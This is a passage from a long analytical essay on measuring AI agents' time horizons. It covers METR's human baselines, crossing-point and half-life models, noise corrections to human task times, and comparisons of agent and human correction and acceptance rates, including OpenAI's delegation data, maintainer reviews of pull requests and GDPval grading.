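A human horizon and an AI horizon are each one point on a curve. The human-relative horizon depends on both full curves, because it is the task length at which they cross. The agent is usually more reliable than people on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones.

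The formula follows from setting the two success rates equal. Write h_A and β_A for the agent's horizon and slope, h_H and β_H for those of people, and t* for the length at which the curves cross. Since both curves use the same logistic function, their success rates are equal when the expressions inside it are equal:

β_A(log h_A − log t*) = β_H(log h_H − log t*)

Collecting the terms in log t* gives:

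log t* = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

The same result is easier to interpret in this form:

t* = h_A × (h_A / h_H)^k, where k = β_H / (β_A − β_H)

The crossing point, t*, is therefore the agent's ordinary horizon multiplied by the ratio of its horizon to the human one, raised to the power k. For GPT-5, h_A is 137 minutes and β_A is about 0.84. The human values are 98 minutes and 0.56, so k is 0.56/0.28, or 2, and t* is 137 × (137/98)², or about 268 minutes. GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's baseliners on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours, and less reliable on longer ones.

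Similar slopes are a problem because they bring β_A − β_H close to zero, which makes k very large. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, nearly three times the human horizon, and almost the same slope as humans. The next table keeps both horizons fixed and changes only the agent's slope.

| Agent's slope compared with the human slope | k | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as steep | 1 | 14 hours |
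| 50% steeper | 2 | 42 hours |
| 20% steeper | 5 | 45 days |
| 10% steeper | 10 | 27 years |
| 5% steeper | 20 | 1.4 million years |

The essay that proposed the measure used METR's fitted values to calculate a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its author warns against reading much into the number. At such lengths the human and agent curves are both close to zero, so which one is higher makes no practical difference. If the slopes were equal, the curves would not cross, and the agent would be ahead at every length. If the agent's slope were 5% shallower than the human slope, the curves would cross at a few millionths of a second, and the agent would be ahead on everything longer. The agent's performance on real tasks would be nearly the same in all three cases.

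The result also depends heavily on the human data that METR distrusts. The essay considers hypothetical baseliners who match METR's actual ones on one-minute tasks but succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. This change cuts Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon from 444 billion minutes to 35.9, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 440 minutes to 39.4. Claude goes from leading by a factor of about a billion to trailing slightly. A measure this sensitive to the human success rate is not ready for use as a headline figure.

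### Is the human-relative horizon growing faster?

The essay found that human-relative horizons had doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizons had doubled every seven months over the same period. It concluded that METR's standard measure understates progress towards human-level reliability, and that the human-relative horizon might become infinite on a particular date, which it placed in 2026 for METR's actual baseliners.

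Much of the faster growth follows from the formula. If every agent had GPT-5's slope, k would always be 2 and t* would be proportional to the cube of h_A. Each time an agent's ordinary horizon doubled, its human-relative horizon would grow eightfold, which is three doublings, so a doubling time of seven months would become 2.3 months. The remaining difference between 2.3 and 1.9 months would have to come from changes in the slopes or from noise.

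The prediction that the horizon would reach infinity depends on agents' slopes becoming as shallow as the human slope. The essay's author acknowledges that this trend is noisy. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's usual method, which estimates a slope for each model, with a version that gives all models the same slope. On tasks held out from the fitting, the shared slope predicted success better on 11 of 12 measures. The differences between models' slopes may therefore be largely noise, and the human-relative horizon magnifies them enormously.

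The essay was still right about the direction. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of roughly 12 hours, and at that length METR's human curve gives a success rate of only 25%. The leading agents had become more reliable than METR's baseliners on most of its tasks. Success rates on each group of tasks would show better than the crossing point of two fitted curves whether the agents were more reliable than well-motivated professionals.

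### Half-lives and what happens on long tasks

All of these crossing points assume that success follows a logistic curve, which is a convenient choice. A comment on the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* points out that many other curves also fit the relationship between success and task length reasonably well. These curves roughly agree in the middle of the range but can differ enormously on long tasks.

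The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a curve with a simple rationale in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Imagine a task as a long chain of steps in which any serious error ruins the result. If each minute's worth of human work carries the same risk of such an error, the chance of success halves with every additional stretch of a certain length, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life:

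p = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is both the half-life and the 50% horizon. An agent with a two-hour half-life succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 39 minutes, and its 99% horizon is less than two minutes. This is a constant-hazard model, where the hazard is the risk of failing in the next stretch of work, given no failure so far.

The Weibull model, a standard tool for studying when machines break down, lets the hazard change:

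p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls as tasks get longer, so success declines more slowly on long tasks. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises.

The following table compares METR's fitted curves with half-life curves that have the same 50% point.

| Task length | People, METR's fit | People, half-life of 98 min | GPT-5, METR's fit | GPT-5, half-life of 137 min |
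|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 90% | 87% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 65% | 67% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 18% | 38% | 30% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 0.1% | 16% | 0.8% |

METR's baseliners failed more short tasks than the half-life model predicts and succeeded at far more long ones. A Weibull curve with κ = 0.4 stays within about four percentage points of METR's human fit at all four task lengths.

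Agents also depart from a constant hazard in the same direction as humans, but by less. The half-life model implies that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. The measured range is a quarter to a sixth, which corresponds to a κ of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. This evidence is indirect because the 80% horizons come from a logistic curve with only two fitted parameters.

A low κ does not prove that people who get through the first hours of a task become less likely to fail because they recover from mistakes better than agents do, though this may be true. These curves compare different tasks of different lengths and do not follow a single attempt from start to finish. The hazard can also appear to fall because the tasks are a mix of easy and hard ones.

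Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on one kind of task and 16 hours on another, and each kind makes up half the tasks of any length. Its overall success rate would be 45% on four-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. A single half-life that gave 45% at four hours would give only 4% at 16. The combined hazard falls as tasks get longer, although the agent never gets better at avoiding errors. METR's results for GPT-5 look like such a mixture, since the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third.

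For people, the pay scheme is another possible explanation. If baseliners guess or give up on many tasks within minutes, they fail many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. This lowers κ, so the human value of 0.4 is no more reliable than the human horizon of 98 minutes.

The choice of model also changes what a human-relative horizon means. Under the half-life model, the curve with the longer half-life is higher at every task length, so the two curves never cross. GPT-5 would then have been more reliable than METR's baseliners at every length. Under the Weibull model, the curves cross at the length given by the earlier formula, with κ in place of the slope β. That length still explodes when agents and people have similar values of κ, so replacing the logistic curve would not remove the instability.

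More human attempts at long tasks would help decide between the models, because their predictions differ most on those tasks. For people with a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, the half-life model predicts one success in about 900 attempts at 16-hour tasks, while the Weibull model with κ = 0.4 predicts about one in six.

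## How far do errors in the human times change the AI results?

METR's human times may be wrong in several ways besides leaving out failed attempts. The effect of an error on the AI results depends heavily on how the error varies from task to task. Random noise makes some tasks look too long and others too short, with no pattern. A constant bias makes every time wrong by the same factor. For example, if all the baseliners worked at half the normal speed, every time would be doubled. A length-dependent bias changes that factor as tasks get longer, so the times might be right for one-hour tasks but double what they should be for 40-hour tasks.

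### Constant bias

Suppose every recorded time t should have been ct, where c is the same for all tasks. If the baseliners were twice as slow as the people METR wants to describe, c is 0.5. The success curve depends on t only through log h − log t, and multiplying both h and t by c makes no difference to that:

log(ch) − log(ct) = log h − log t

The curve therefore fits the agent's successes and failures exactly as well as before, with the same slope, and the agent's horizon becomes ch.

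The trend in horizons is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₂ h = a + d/D

Here d is a model's release date, D is the doubling time and a is the starting level. Multiplying every horizon by c adds log₂ c to a and does not change D. On a log-scale chart of horizons against release dates, all the points move up or down by the same distance.

A constant bias in the human times changes the date at which agents reach a given horizon. A tenfold error amounts to 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date by just under two years at the original study's 207-day doubling time and by one year at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

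### Length-dependent bias

A simple formula for a bias that changes with length is

true time = c·t^γ

When γ is 1, every recorded time is off by the same factor. When γ is below 1, the recorded times exaggerate the difference between short and long tasks, and when it is above 1 they understate it. The logarithm of the true time is log c + γ log t, so each doubling of the recorded time corresponds to γ doublings of the true time. The same conversion applies to horizons, so if the measured doubling time is D, the true one is D/γ. For example, if the measured doubling time is 3.6 months and γ is 0.8, the true one is 4.5 months.

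The following table shows both kinds of bias for four invented agents, released 7.2 months apart. In the last column, the times for one-hour tasks are correct and γ is 0.8.

| Months since first release | Measured horizon | True horizon if all times are twice too long | True horizon if γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 7.2 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| 14.4 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours |
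| 21.6 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 28 hours |
| **Doubling time** | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 4.5 months |

A bias that varies with task length also distorts how reliable agents look. If the measured slope of the success curve is β, the true slope is β/γ. An agent with a measured slope of 1 appears to have an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, but if γ is 0.8, the true ratio is about a third.

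The known problems with METR's times affect γ in different directions. Leaving out failed attempts shortens the measured times of long tasks most, which implies a γ above 1. The gap between contractors and maintainers also implies a γ above 1 if the goal is to measure expert times, because the contractors lost proportionally more time on short jobs. Random noise implies a γ below 1, because it tends to exaggerate the lengths of the longest tasks.

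### How noisy the human times are

In METR's note of 20 March 2026 on its modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry estimates the size of the random errors. For baseline attempts, he used tasks that several people had finished and assumed that each person's time is the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. He found that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length. For researchers' estimates, he used tasks that had been estimated first and later had successful baseline attempts, and found that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

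The logarithm of the measured time has a standard deviation of 0.78 for a single attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging three successful attempts reduces the standard deviation to 0.78/√3, or 0.45, so 80% of task lengths would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true value. By the same arithmetic, one estimate carries only about half as much information as a baseline attempt. The lower precision of estimates matters most for the long tasks, because most of them have estimated lengths.

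The estimates may be less accurate than these figures suggest. Barry could check them only on tasks that at least one baseliner had finished, and tasks that no baseliner finished are probably harder to estimate. In an earlier online discussion, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates for some tasks were within a factor of three of the baseliners' average, whereas a standard deviation of 1.05 would put 70% of them in that range.

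Random errors in the human time estimates do not cancel out among the longest tasks, even in a suite of a couple of hundred. Suppose a suite has 90 tasks that take four hours and 10 that take 16 hours. The estimates are right for 80% of tasks, four times too high for 10% and four times too low for the other 10%. Nine of the four-hour tasks are then labelled as 16 hours, along with eight of the real 16-hour tasks, so more than half of the tasks with that label really take four hours.

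An agent that always succeeds at four-hour tasks and never at 16-hour ones would succeed at 9 of the 17 tasks labelled 16 hours, or 53%. Its measured 50% horizon would therefore be about 16 hours, even though it fails every task that really takes that long. This happens even with symmetrical errors, because there are more short tasks to mislabel as long than long tasks to mislabel as short.

Noise in the human times has the opposite effect on the 80% horizon. When the human time recorded for a long task is too short, a capable agent that fails the task appears to fail an easy one. These apparent failures flatten the success curve and reduce the task length at which the agent appears to succeed 80% of the time.

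### Estimating the effect by adding more noise

Nobody can remove the errors from the human times without knowing the true lengths, but anyone can add more errors and watch what happens. Barry's note does this with a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate":

1. Multiply the task lengths by random factors, using larger factors for estimated lengths than for lengths based on several attempts.
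2. Refit the success curve and record the agent's new horizon. Repeat this with 200 sets of random factors, and then again for other amounts of noise.
3. Fit a curve to the relationship between the added noise and the horizon.
4. Follow that curve backwards, past the real data, to the point where it implies no noise at all.

Barry used a number, λ, for the amount of added noise. At λ = 0 the data are METR's originals, and at λ = 1 the noise variance is about twice as large. He assumed that the horizon changes in proportion to e^(bλ), with b taken from the simulations, and then set λ to −1 to represent data without errors.

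For Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, the 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a 36% reduction. That is about two thirds of a doubling, or only about three months of progress at TH1.1's doubling time of 131 days. The 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the example is now useful mainly for its method.

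SIMEX extrapolates into a range where there are no data, and Barry warns against relying on its exact results. Adding roughly as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left Claude Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. The result also depends on the assumed size and form of the noise, both uncertain. The note suggests a reduction of about 30% in the leading models' horizons but does not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

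The direction of the correction is better supported than its size, because the invented example above gives a reason to expect that direction. The correction also brought the results of different statistical models closer together. Barry tried five, including a Weibull curve and one with the same slope for every agent. Four of them put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon between about 8 and 12 hours without the correction, and between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes with it. The fifth, a flexible curve called LOESS, gave no corrected 50% horizon because the added noise sometimes kept it from crossing 50%. For AI models released before Claude Opus 4.5, the noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon, because their horizons were well below the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

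A cruder test capped every task length at eight hours. This lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few extreme overestimates of task length don't explain the long horizons. The test can't rule out smaller errors, because the cap doesn't change a two-hour task estimated at six hours.

### Other causes of uncertainty

There are reasons besides the human times to doubt a figure like 12 hours. The next table compares the SIMEX result with other changes Barry made to the analysis.

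| Analysis | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correcting for noise with SIMEX | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Using only private tasks and correcting for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the agent's 50% horizon falls even though its record improves. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make it shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve steepens, which lowers the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

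The large effect of removing the public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems whose eight-hour length is a time limit. On four of these problems, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. A few tasks whose lengths nobody had measured can therefore change a leading model's horizon by several hours.

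All of these results are within the 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours that Cotra reported for the model, although the last is right at the bottom. That interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from errors in their lengths. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

### What happens to the doubling time

In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler examined how much the errors affect the trend as well as individual models. METR's method treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler accounted for the uncertainty from having few attempts behind each time, and only an estimate for some tasks, and carried it through to the horizons and the doubling time. AI wrote practically all of the code, which is public.

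Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. The increase is modest because the intervals were already wide, and because independent errors partly cancel out across tasks. A systematic error, with all the human times wrong in the same direction, would have a much larger effect. If the error were as large as the typical difference in speed between two people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 either way. GPT-5's horizon, which is 214 minutes on TH1.1, could then be as low as about an hour and a half or as high as just over eight hours. The factor of 2.3 is close to Barry's figures, in which one standard deviation is a factor of 2.2.

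The doubling time, by contrast, always changed by less than 10%, or about 11 days on a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR's switch to TH1.1 had a larger effect, shortening the doubling time for models since 2023 by about a fifth. METR (2026) described the trend at the time as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The choice of tasks has affected the measured pace more than errors in the human times have.

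Two other analyses support the view that noise in the human times has little effect on the trend. Kwa and colleagues tested their forecast of when AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in several ways, including multiplying every task length by a random factor drawn from the actual spread of baseline times. With all the sources of noise combined, the 80% interval for that date was only about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. Korenblit refitted METR's data with a model that allows for measurement error, raised the assumed noise in the estimates from 0.8 to 1.25 to match Barry's recollection, and reported that this "doesn't change a lot".

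Changes in the trend have mattered much more. Kwa and colleagues' two-year interval leaves out both these changes and doubts about how well their results apply to real work, which they said together accounted for most of their uncertainty. At 3.6 months per doubling, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would need about seven and a half months to reach 167 hours. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, it would need another 3.6 months. The shape of the trend is also uncertain, and better human times would not settle it. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four plausible trends to the TH1.1 data and found that they described the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

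### The bias that nobody has tested

The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger baseliners did the harder tasks, which is the bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. Assigning tasks this way would be sensible for getting long ones finished. The same pattern could arise unplanned if weaker baseliners gave up on hard tasks and METR left out their attempts.

Suppose the people who finished 16-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who finished 15-minute tasks. The slower group would then need 32 hours for the long tasks. The recorded times differ by a factor of 64, but the slower group's times would differ by a factor of 128. That makes γ equal to log 128/log 64, or 7/6. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then be corrected to 3.1 months, which means progress would be faster than METR's chart indicates.

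ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this. Records of which person attempted which task should be enough to estimate each person's speed and each task's length together, provided the same people worked on both short and long tasks. In the invented example, the difference in speed is quite large, yet the doubling time changes by only 14%. To halve the doubling time, γ would have to be 2, and the people on 16-hour tasks would have to be 64 times as fast as those on 15-minute tasks.

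### A case where different times gave a different trend

SWE-bench Verified uses a different kind of human time from METR's own tasks, and its doubling time is also very different, at about 70 days compared with 143. Its human times are annotators' estimates of how long each task would take an engineer who already knows the code a little.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the annotators' times are partly responsible, because their times for the easiest issues are too short compared with the baseliners'. Weaker models can solve only the easiest issues, so their horizons are too short, while stronger models' horizons are about right. This makes the gap between them look too large and progress look too fast.

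The formula for length-dependent bias gives a rough estimate of this effect. The four issues that annotators put at under 15 minutes took METR's baseliners 33 minutes on average (a geometric mean), and the two that annotators put at one to four hours took about two and a half hours, or about 4.5 times as long. If the annotators' categories stand for roughly seven and a half minutes and two hours, their times differ by a factor of 16. The γ for converting annotators' times into baseliners' times would then be log 4.5/log 16, or 0.54, and the doubling time of 70 days would become about 130 days.

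On this estimate, the time labels could explain most of the gap between 70 and 143 days. But the estimate is based on only six issues and a guess about what "under 15 minutes" means. Using five minutes instead of seven and a half gives a doubling time of about 150 days, and using ten gives about 115. The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of work, and AI may have improved at different speeds on each. Still, a γ of around one half is a much larger distortion than any ErnestScribbler found within METR's data. Doubling times from benchmarks that measure human time in different ways are not directly comparable.

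### Equal multiples are not always equal progress

Perfect human times would still leave a problem, because a task that takes people ten times as long is not always much harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian examined this in October 2026 with item-response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, from who answered what correctly. Here the questions are METR's tasks and the students are AI models. In its simplest form, the model is

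p = σ(α − θ)

where α is the agent's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and σ is the same logistic function as before. A second curve, f, converts human time into expected difficulty. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which f equals the agent's ability. METR's method in effect assumes that f is a straight line in the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, and required only that it never fall.

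The spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Within the flat stretch, human time is a very weak predictor of whether an agent will complete a task, so a small gain in ability can produce a large jump in the horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that difficulty rises by 0.2 points per doubling of human time inside the flat stretch and by 1 point per doubling above it. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes then takes a gain of about 0.7 points, while a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes about 3.3.

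The evidence for the flat range is fairly good. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their two models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly those of the GPT-4 era, and some of these agents' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest agents.

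Errors in the human times could contribute to the flat range, since noise hides real differences between tasks. But Barry found no clear sign that baseline noise varies with task length, so noise alone would not explain why the curve is flat in this range and steep elsewhere. The time baseliners spent on instructions and on submitting answers is a more likely contributor. Nguyen and Fithian do not try to separate these explanations. They assume the human times are meaningful and well measured, and test only whether those times predict difficulty and whether they do so equally well at every length.

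One of Nguyen and Fithian's findings complicates the warning about equal multiples. When they rescaled their estimates of ability and plotted them on METR's chart, the estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Their own time horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's straight line uses an agent's results on every task, so the flat range has little effect on the agent's position on the chart. The published figures therefore seem to track general ability on the task suite well, even where they are inaccurate as numbers of minutes. Equal distances on METR's chart may be closer to equal gains in ability than equal multiples of a correctly estimated time horizon would be.

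That match is a coincidence of this task suite and would not have held if the curve had been further from a straight line. Human time predicts AI success less well in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video-understanding tasks in which human time correlated only weakly with AI success.

The curve may also not stay straight for tasks longer than the 30 hours that TH1.1 covers. If difficulty for AI levels off between, say, one week and one month of human work, horizons will rise sharply when agents reach that range, even if agents are improving no faster than before. If difficulty rises more steeply there, horizons will seem to stall even though agents keep improving at the same rate.

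## How often do agents need correction, and how often would a person?

In METR's tests, agents work alone until a program scores the result. In a workplace, someone can step in when an agent goes wrong, or send back what it produces. The correction rate is the share of pieces of work that another person has to redirect, repair or send back. AI companies have started to publish such figures for their agents, but few researchers have measured how often people need correction on the same work.

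### Delegated research at OpenAI

The largest recent set of figures comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. The company estimated how often coding agents finish the tasks that its own researchers give them without anyone intervening. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two groups of tasks:

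| Estimated human time | Success without intervention, March | Success without intervention, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), describes how OpenAI previously judged such tasks. OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts other agents' work by outcome. The company grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The November comparison uses an updated method, so the two reports' figures do not form a single series.

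Each of these choices affects the result. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Research tasks with unclear outcomes may also be the ones where agents most need supervision.

The time estimates are another source of error. METR's estimates usually fall within a factor of four of the true length. If these are about as noisy, only around a quarter of the tasks estimated at just under three hours would take a person two to four hours, and many of the rest would belong in a different row of the table.

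An agent that can't finish a task alone may still succeed with help. In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. If the same was true in March, when 13% of these tasks succeeded without help, the total success rate would have been above 26%. This figure is rough because it combines two methods.

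Counting tasks that succeeded after human help as failures makes agents look worse than they are. From 1 August to 18 October, OpenAI estimated success without intervention at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The summary of Udinmwen's TechRadar article (2026) on the report presents the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate, but some of that 75% may have succeeded after a researcher gave a hint.

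### What the rise since March does and doesn't show

The gap between 79% and 25% also makes the trend hard to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose monitoring makes up 20% of tasks and writing this kind of code makes up the rest. The overall success rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to half of the tasks, the rate rises to 52%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of work.

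There is some evidence of a shift in this direction. OpenAI found that the use of agents to monitor runs grew notably between January and August. But it also found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which probably lowered the success rate. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task can be routine or require difficult decisions. The change in delegation could therefore have exaggerated the agents' improvement or hidden some of it. Running March's agents on October's tasks would distinguish between these possibilities.

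Fitting METR's success curve to the OpenAI figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two groups, gives a rough time horizon. The October rates give a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. The March rates give about 50 minutes, but this extrapolates below the shorter group. On these numbers, the horizon doubled about every five months.

That pace isn't far from METR's, but the time horizons are much shorter. The best agents on METR's tasks can finish work that takes a person about a week, while OpenAI's agents finish only about half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Several differences could contribute to this gap. Any intervention counts against OpenAI's agents, even if they would have recovered by themselves. Their tasks come from a large private codebase and may depend on things the researcher never wrote down. The time estimates may also assume a researcher who already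 knows the project and so needs less time than METR's baseliners would.

### Is there a human rate for the same tasks?

OpenAI's figures use people only as a standard of measurement. Its September report gives no human success rate, and neither EconoTimes nor The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions one in the November report.

METR's human success rates are a poor substitute for those of OpenAI researchers. METR's baseliners were new to the work, had weak incentives to finish, and attempted different tasks that a program scored. An OpenAI researcher who does one of the agents' tasks as part of the job would probably succeed more often, given enough time. The curve METR fitted to its baseliners gives success rates of 42% at 2.8 hours and 33% at 5.7 hours, almost the same as the agents' 46% and 35% in October, but this is a coincidence and doesn't show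 that agents have caught up with people at OpenAI.

It is less clear whether that researcher would succeed *without intervention*. People ask colleagues which dataset to use, or show someone a first result before continuing. A manager may also change the request halfway through. If the same rule applied to people, a new employee who asked one sensible question and then did excellent work might not count as a success. Measuring the human rate fairly would mean giving colleagues some of the same requests and recording every intervention, defined the same way.

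Anthropic measures how much of its work Claude leads, but this doesn't fill the gap either. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It estimates how much of the work goes mainly to an agent, not how often the agent succeeds, and an agent could lead a task and still need correction several times.

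### Costlier tasks of the same length

METR's November update offers a partial explanation for the gap between its results and OpenAI's. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents do somewhat worse on costlier tasks than on cheaper ones of the same length, and that results on the costlier tasks are closer to OpenAI's.

What this result means depends on what makes a task expensive. METR's separate measure, the expenditure horizon, includes spending on running the AI, computing power for experiments and human labour. It is the budget at which people start to give better returns than an agent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model quickly, in which people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

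If cost in the November comparison also includes computing power, expensive experiments could explain the weaker results. An agent can try fifty fixes for a small bug in a few minutes, but when every attempt takes hours on expensive processors, it has to judge which experiment is worth running before it sees any results. If cost mainly reflects wages, the costlier tasks are probably those that need scarcer expertise, and the weaker results would have little to do with expensive experiments.

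People might also do worse on the costlier tasks, because they too have fewer chances to learn from mistakes when each experiment is expensive. Without human success rates for cheap and costly tasks of the same length, the result doesn't show that agents are particularly weak at costly ones.

### Would a maintainer accept the work?

Code can pass automated tests and still have problems that would lead a colleague to send it back. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead. Some of that drop may come from the strictness of the judges rather than the agents' work, since people also have their work sent back.

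In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR researchers Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written pull requests. A pull request, or PR, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had accepted.

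The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, which the projects had already merged. Standards may have changed since then, and two careful reviewers can disagree about the same code. Even a perfect agent might therefore have only about 68% of its work accepted in this study.

Whitfill and colleagues corrected the AI results by dividing them by the human rate:

corrected AI rate = AI acceptance rate / human acceptance rate

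If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's changes and 68% of human changes, the agent's corrected rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. Without this correction, a reader would conclude that two thirds of the agent's work was unacceptable, rather than half.

After this correction, maintainers still would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the corrected acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the agents' score on those tests. Maintainers rejected changes that broke other code, ignored the project's conventions or did not really fix the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the result is better evidence of the gap between test scores and reviewers' decisions than of the quality of current agents' code.

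The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human changes. A simple 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected rate in the example between 42% and 62%. This range doesn't account for uncertainty in the AI rate or for there being only four maintainers.

Dividing by the human rate also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. Let q be the share of the agent's changes that are good enough, s the chance that a maintainer accepts a good change, and f the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one. The observed acceptance rate, a, is then

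a = qs + (1 − q)f

and solving for q gives

q = (a − f) / (s − f)

When f is zero, this reduces to the simple division. But if maintainers mistakenly accept 10% of bad changes, an agent with a = 0.34 produces good ones only 41% of the time, and if they accept 20%, only 29%. Estimating f would require giving maintainers some changes known to be bad.

Another difference favours the people, because the study compares their final drafts with the agents' first drafts. The human changes had gone through review before the projects merged them, so many had probably improved in response to comments, but the agents had no chance to revise. The people's own first drafts would be a better comparison, and maintainers would presumably have accepted fewer than 68% of those.

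### Expert graders in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, extends this kind of comparison beyond software to tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and produced a finished result for each. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the human's result with an AI model's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

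The expert graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI built an automated grader to imitate them, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. At these rates, any single verdict is unreliable, whether it comes from an expert or the automated grader.

A simplified model shows how such disagreement distorts a result. Ignore ties, and suppose that one of the two pieces of work is really better and that each grader recognises it with probability r, independently of the other. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

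r² + (1 − r)² = 0.71

This gives r = 0.82, so a single grader picks the better work about four times in five. If an AI's work is really better on 30% of tasks, graders will prefer it on 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.18, or about 37%. If it is better on 70%, they will prefer it on about 63%. Disagreement among graders therefore moves every score towards 50%, making weak models' scores too high and strong models' scores too low.

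This type of comparison has a built-in human reference point. If a second, equally skilled professional did each task and there were no ties, graders would prefer the second professional's work about half the time. A 50% win rate therefore means that the model is level with the professionals who wrote the tasks, not that it fails half of its work. A test with a fixed pass mark has no human reference point unless someone measures how often people pass.

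In GDPval, however, the human and the model do not start with the same knowledge. The professional who did the work also wrote the task, often from a project they knew well, so they knew what a good result should look like. A better comparison would use a second professional who had only the written instructions and files. GDPval's tasks also require a finished product in one attempt, so the results do not show how many rounds of correction the human or the model would need.

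### The Remote Labor Index and the missing second freelancer

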